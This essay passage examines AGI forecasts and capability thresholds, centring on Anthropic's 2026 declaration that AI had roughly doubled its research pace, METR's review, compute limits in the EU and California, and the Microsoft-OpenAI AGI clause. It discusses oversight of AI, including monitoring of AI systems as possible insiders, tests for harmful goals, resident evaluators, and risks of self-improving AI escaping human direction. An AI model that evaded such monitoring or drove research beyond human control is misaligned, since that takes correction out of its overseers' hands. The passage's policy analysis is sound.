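Some of the difference between forecasts of AGI next year and forecasts of AGI in twenty years is real disagreement. Kokotajlo and Erdil have forecast the same event, AI that can replace people in 99% of remote jobs, and their dates were far apart. But Legg and Ord forecast different events, and both could be right if minimal AGI arrives in 2027 and takes about another decade to transform the world. Whether that delay occurs depends on the bottlenecks discussed earlier, so a forecast of the delay would be more informative to a government than either date.

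Ord also warns against reading too much into a median. Kokotajlo considers 2028 the most likely year for his event but gives only a 27% chance that it will have happened by then, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord suggests that a policymaker who understood this would conclude that Kokotajlo has "no idea when it will happen". Ord admits that this overstates the uncertainty a little, but it is closer to Kokotajlo's view than "four years" is.

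### Milestones that people can check

Ord's own event is hard to check. In the discussion after his essay, a critic predicted that people would argue for years about whether AI could take over, just as they have about whether AGI is here. It is also unclear how anyone could tell that half of all people were *permanently* unemployable, rather than just unemployed. Ord's threshold might therefore become much less useful as we approach it, as he says of AGI.

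Ord accepted that his examples were vague and might happen at different times, but replied that he wants to know how long people have to prepare, for instance by making AI safe, and that he could not learn this from the date of any event he could define precisely. If he forecast when AI could replace people in 99% of remote jobs, he would need a second forecast of how that date relates to the deadline for preparing. He would also have to work out whether the last 1% of jobs included some that only a person may do, for legal or personal reasons, although this has nothing to do with whether AI is dangerous.

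Both arguments are good, and which matters more depends on what the forecast is for. A rough date is enough for planning a career, but two people who want to find out which of them was right need a forecast they can check.

AI has improved fastest on tasks that a computer can mark. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports this pattern in software engineering. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* treats the gap between such clean tasks and messy real work as one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. The same tasks also make convenient milestones, so if forecasters choose milestones because they are easy to check, AI will tend to reach them before the changes they were supposed to represent.

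Sarma and colleagues advise planners to reconsider long timelines once AI can complete several-week software projects on its own. They don't specify whether the projects come with automatic tests, and that may determine whether AI has already met this condition.

### Forecasting several things at once

Sarma and colleagues recommend following several indicators, such as time horizons, private tests and the share of AI research that AI carries out, rather than waiting for one event. Forecasts of these indicators are useful because they can quickly be shown to be wrong. In the 2026 survey, experts predicted that the longest task AI could complete with 80% reliability would rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

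Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared other forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

The company heads may still be wrong about AGI. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which 421 people predicted several measures of AI progress for 2025. Epoch AI checked the results in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* and found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 had done about as well as those who expected it later. The two groups must therefore disagree mostly about something the measures did not capture, such as how much a higher test score changes the world.

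Forecasting a rate instead of a date avoids having to say when AI becomes "general", but participants in METR's pilot, which asked about a rate, still interpreted the question differently. The pilot's most promising result came from asking participants to assume that AI was beating human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. Under that assumption, the superforecasters raised their estimate of a threefold acceleration from 8% to 18%, while the experts stayed at about 20%. Most of the two groups' disagreement about acceleration had been about whether AI would become that capable, which researchers can test by giving it such projects.

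## Thresholds in company policies, laws and contracts

A company or government that attaches duties to an event has to decide whether the event has happened, even if forecasters are still arguing about it years later. In November 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether AI was doubling the pace of its own progress, because Anthropic's safety policy sets out extra precautions for that point. The measurements were very close to double. Anthropic and the evaluator METR left an unusually full record of how people apply a set threshold to something they cannot measure precisely.

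### Anthropic's rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists levels of AI capability that the company considers dangerous and describes what it plans to do at each. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company can reach the threshold for automated research in two ways under the version of the policy in force since July 2026. It could build a model able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or its models could improve as much in one year as they normally would in two.

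A doubling counts only if AI, as opposed to extra staff or computing power, plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic compares the doubled pace with both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it sustained before AI helped much. It can declare the threshold met when it expects a doubling, without waiting to observe one.

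The figure of two is a set threshold. OpenAI chose a different one in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, where the most serious level of self-improvement included progress five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's condition about further acceleration is closer to a natural threshold, since it is nearly the same as r being above 1.

Anthropic also chose to measure progress rather than its researchers' productivity, which made a large difference to when the threshold would be crossed. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024 to estimate that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. This was his personal view, and some of his colleagues dispute it. On his estimate, Anthropic would have crossed a threshold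 for doubled productivity by mid-2026.

### The August risk report

Anthropic publishes risk reports that apply the policy to its current models. In the February 2026 report, it argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before it could fully automate the work.

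The next report came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company seemed less sure than before because the best tests had saturated, with models now scoring too near the top for the tests to distinguish between them. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged. It adds that, in the public version of the report, the company judged its research to be significantly faster with AI's help, but less than twice as fast.

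METR also saw the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. From the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, at which two years of progress would take just over a year. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

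"Less than two" was therefore accurate but misleading. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Saying which side of a set threshold something is on means little without saying how far it is from the threshold, and here the distance was far smaller than the measurement error.

### What METR measured in October

On the same day, METR published its own assessment of Anthropic's pace, which Cotra used to infer how much AI was helping researchers. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

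Their main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, including scores for models the company had not released. The table compares the pace since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
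| Index that includes models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. If we treat it as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about 40% of the curve lies above two. So even under the narrowest range in the table, it is plausible that Anthropic had passed two, though slightly more likely that it had not. METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

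METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this into a pace 1.7 times what it would be without AI. A rule with two baselines can therefore give two answers, because Anthropic's pace was about twice its own past pace but 1.7 times what it could have managed in October 2026 without AI.

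Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the material METR saw but could not describe. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR took no payment, but one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

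### Three versions of a prospectus

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and had to describe its risks to investors. In its first filing, on 26 October, it warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, as Zinner reports, it admitted in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that this had already happened to it. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy.

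On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing again and declared that the threshold had been met. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

The day before this declaration, Anthropic had published the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic wrote that it did not think Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers. The two documents are compatible, because a company can expect its next few models to complete a doubling that the current one has not.

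Zinner found no announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its safety policy web page. The news appeared in the prospectus instead because American law makes a company liable to investors for misleading statements there, so Anthropic's lawyers had to keep the paragraph about the threshold up to date. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 17 November, and the shares began trading two days later.

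Anthropic had a good argument for acting on expectation. It wrote in the filing that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators", and by the time a faster trend shows up in test scores, the research that produced it is over. But expectations are harder to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its forecasts were among the material METR could not discuss. If progress slows in 2027, nobody outside the company will be able to tell whether the forecast was reasonable when Anthropic made it.

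### What the declaration changed

Very little changed at first. In the filing, Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. Its policy describes a state called "eyes on everything", in which it records critical AI development work and uses AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. The company also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models have harmful goals, and better internal testing of its products' safeguards. Outside reviewers are to examine its reports on all this.

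None of these plans requires Anthropic to slow down. The policy includes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. In June 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that the company would slow or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same, arguing that a halt by one company would merely change who was in the lead. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the AI commentator Mowshowitz read the October filing as a plan to make AI that improves AI the core of the business, with a warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed.

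Passing the threshold therefore serves as a warning but doesn't require Anthropic to stop training new models. This probably made it easier to declare that the threshold had been passed. If Anthropic had been obliged to stop training just before selling shares, its managers would have had a strong reason to stress that 1.97 is less than 2. But, as in the cooperation games, a target without a penalty doesn't restrain anyone.

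### Critics, defenders and another explanation

Cotra concluded on 6 November, four days before the declaration, that Anthropic had already met its threshold. She considered METR's report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) was less surprised, since Anthropic's system cards had already given estimates of at least 1.5 and then about 1.7. He thought a single jump could still explain the public models alone, but not the unreleased ones. He praised Anthropic for letting METR in, regretted the redactions, and suggested that Congress demand the full report.

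Brinsa objects to the delay because, if a model helps build its successor, oversight has to happen between an advance inside the company and its disclosure. METR's finding about the models of 15 July became public 16 weeks after that date. At twice its old pace, Anthropic would have made 32 weeks' worth of progress in that time.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This argument is serious, because publishing a method for accelerating research might bring about the danger the threshold is meant to warn of, but it is also convenient for the company. It is stronger for the methods themselves than for forecasts of test scores, from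 which a rival could learn much less.

Other people doubt that AI caused the doubling. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments by the blogger nostalgebraist, points out in a reply to METR's report that OpenAI and Anthropic each roughly doubled their pace of progress once, OpenAI in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic in late 2025. If coding agents had caused the change of late 2025, we might expect the leading edge of the industry to have sped up again, to four times its original pace, but it did not. Perhaps Anthropic was late in getting the same benefit from reinforcement learning.

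This fits METR's view that factors other than AI were important in late 2025. METR thinks AI is the main reason the fast pace has *continued*, but Anthropic redacted the evidence for this, so outsiders cannot settle the question. Under Anthropic's rule, however, the threshold is met if it is plausible that AI accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. A sceptic would need to rule AI out as a major cause to show that the threshold had not been met, and nostalgebraist's comparison of two companies is too weak for that.

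Tom Davidson, one of the Forethought researchers who estimated r, writes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that he is now much more confident that AI will soon do all of AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating. A doubling achieved mostly with extra research labour is evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power prevents any large speed-up, but it is little evidence about whether that shortage will matter later. Lifland and colleagues went further, and all of them now expect that in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI, unless somebody deliberately slows progress.

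Google, by contrast, listed both of its thresholds for AI research as "not reached" for its Gemini 4 Argon model, according to the forecasting service FutureSearch. The two companies define their thresholds differently, so this doesn't show that Google's research is moving more slowly.

### Compute and revenue limits

Lawmakers have mostly based thresholds on quantities that a company can read from its own records, rather than on capability or pace. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider then has to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

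California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents.

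These limits are easy to apply because companies plan their training runs and can calculate in advance when a run will pass a limit. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second will reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. European law takes advantage of this by requiring the provider to notify the authorities within two weeks of passing the limit *or of learning that it will*. Anthropic's rule also covers expected crossings, but predicting them requires a judgement about future research rather than simple multiplication.

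Compute limits go out of date. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations to train today will need only 10²⁵ in about two years. At the higher estimate of tenfold a year, this will take one year. A fixed limit will then fail to cover models as dangerous as those it was meant to cover. As computing gets cheaper, more and more ordinary models will exceed the limit. Training limits also leave out the computing power a model uses when it answers, which has become an important source of ability since reasoning models arrived.

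Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, gave a related reason for vetoing an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which still relies on compute but requires a state agency to review the definitions every year. The European Commission can change its own compute threshold, and can also designate a model below it using other evidence, such as test results and the number of users.

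A revenue limit does not measure how dangerous a model is. A developer that earns $499 million has fewer duties than one that earns $501 million, even if their models are identical. Lawmakers accept this because they want to spare small companies the cost of complying. This makes sense as long as only large companies can afford to build dangerous models, which becomes less certain as algorithms improve.

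SB 53 also gives legal force to thresholds that companies set for themselves. A large developer has to publish how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, and California can fine it up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. The state therefore doesn't need to know the right threshold. But a company can choose a lenient threshold, or change a strict one as its models approach it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

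### The AGI clause

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, the two companies agreed that Microsoft's rights would not extend to AGI, defined as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved it. The exclusion was meant to prevent an investor from controlling a technology that OpenAI intended to develop for everyone's benefit.

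This mattered little at the time, because AGI seemed far away. As OpenAI's models improved, the clause became a problem for both companies. OpenAI's board could deprive its largest investor of future technology by declaring that AGI had arrived, and Microsoft had an equally strong interest in denying it. In December 2024 *The Information* reported that the companies had also agreed on a financial test, which defined AGI as systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits. Accountants could check whether a system met this test, but profit has little to do with generality. A very popular chatbot could pass, while a system that made great scientific discoveries would fail if they were given away.

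*Wired* reported in June 2025 that an unpublished OpenAI paper had complicated the company's talks with Microsoft. The paper ranked AI systems on a scale of several levels instead of defining AGI by a single threshold. Researchers would naturally describe gradual progress this way, but the contract required a yes-or-no judgment about AGI.

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. They also made less depend on the declaration by extending Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, whether or not AGI arrived first. In April 2026 they reportedly removed the AGI clause.

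The panel would have taken the decision away from a party with a stake in it, but it would still have had to apply a term when experts disagree by a decade or more about when it applies. A calendar date doesn't depend on what AI can do, and both sides can plan around it. However, the contract no longer reserves the most powerful systems for a public purpose, which was why OpenAI had wanted the threshold.

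### Graded duties and continuous monitoring

Much of the trouble in these cases comes from attaching a large change in duties to a small change in a measurement. One remedy is to let the duties rise in steps, as the European and Californian laws partly do. Another is to let them rise continuously. Suppose a company needed an outside review every 12/s months, where s is its pace relative to the baseline, so that each review covered a year's worth of progress at the old rate:

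| Pace relative to baseline | Time between reviews |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 8 months |
| 1.97 | 6.1 months |
| 2.0 | 6 months |
| 3.0 | 4 months |

Under this rule, the difference between 1.97 and 2 would be about three days, and hardly anybody would argue about it. The company would still have to measure its pace, however. METR's widest range, from 1.1 to 2.9, would give a period of between eleven months and just over four months.

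Fixed thresholds make it easier to check a company against its commitments. Because Anthropic's policy contained the number two, METR could compare the company's private figures with a public commitment and point out how close they were. Without that number, Anthropic could have gone on describing its research as "significantly faster" indefinitely. Staff, journalists and rivals can also all ask about the same number. Graded duties keep this advantage only if the company has to publish its position on the scale.

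Continuous monitoring is meant to replace occasional verdicts with a steady supply of information. In September 2026 Anthropic proposed practical metrics for tracking the speed of AI development (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The next month it gave six METR staff access much like that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

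Evaluators inside a company can see a model when staff start to use it, often well before the public does. This avoids the delay that Brinsa complains of, at least for the evaluators. But a bank examiner matters because a regulator can act on what the examiner finds, and METR has no such power over Anthropic. Monitoring also doesn't settle which findings would justify stepping in, so someone still has to set that threshold in advance.

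### Amodei's proposed wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and resident evaluators at the leading AI companies, and would let governments block risky training. He also suggested a delay of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

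The wait affects the feedback loop by setting a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. Even if training took no time at all, a company could complete the loop at most six times a year with a 60-day wait and four times with a 90-day one. By Ord's proof, that would rule out a singularity. Progress could still be extremely fast, because the rule doesn't limit the size of each step. The wait would give evaluators time to examine each model before its successor depended on it, which addresses the risk better than an alarm after the pace has doubled.

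Regulators could apply the wait without measuring the pace of research, but they would need to define "much stronger". If it meant eight points on a capability index, a company could avoid the wait by improving its model by four points, using it, and then improving it by another four. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had been through a wait, instead of with its immediate predecessor. They would also need to see how companies use their models internally, since a breach would happen entirely within the company.

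David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. This criticism is somewhat convincing for testing and paperwork, which cost a small company proportionally more. It is less convincing for the wait, which hurts the leading company most. Foreign competition is a bigger problem, because a company that waits 90 days could lose its lead to a foreign rival that does not. Anthropic has asked for rules that bind everyone for this reason.

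### Burnham's tipping point

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned on 30 November 2026 that the world might be near a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. He called on countries to "draw a line in the sand" by agreeing that humans must always remain in control. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham has indicated that he wants international principles before a British law on AI.

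His speech combined a natural threshold, the tipping point, with one that people set, the line in the sand. A tipping point would depend on how strongly AI's improvements feed back into research, while the line in the sand concerns who directs the research, so AI could cross one without the other. People could direct every experiment even as the feedback loop sped up, and an AI that nobody directed might improve only slowly.

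Countries may find it easier to agree on human control, which almost nobody opposes, than on a numerical threshold. But requiring human control would not have flagged the one threshold that a company has declared met. According to Bot Mutiny's account of METR's assessment, AI in October could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers were still in charge, while their models were improving about twice as fast as before.
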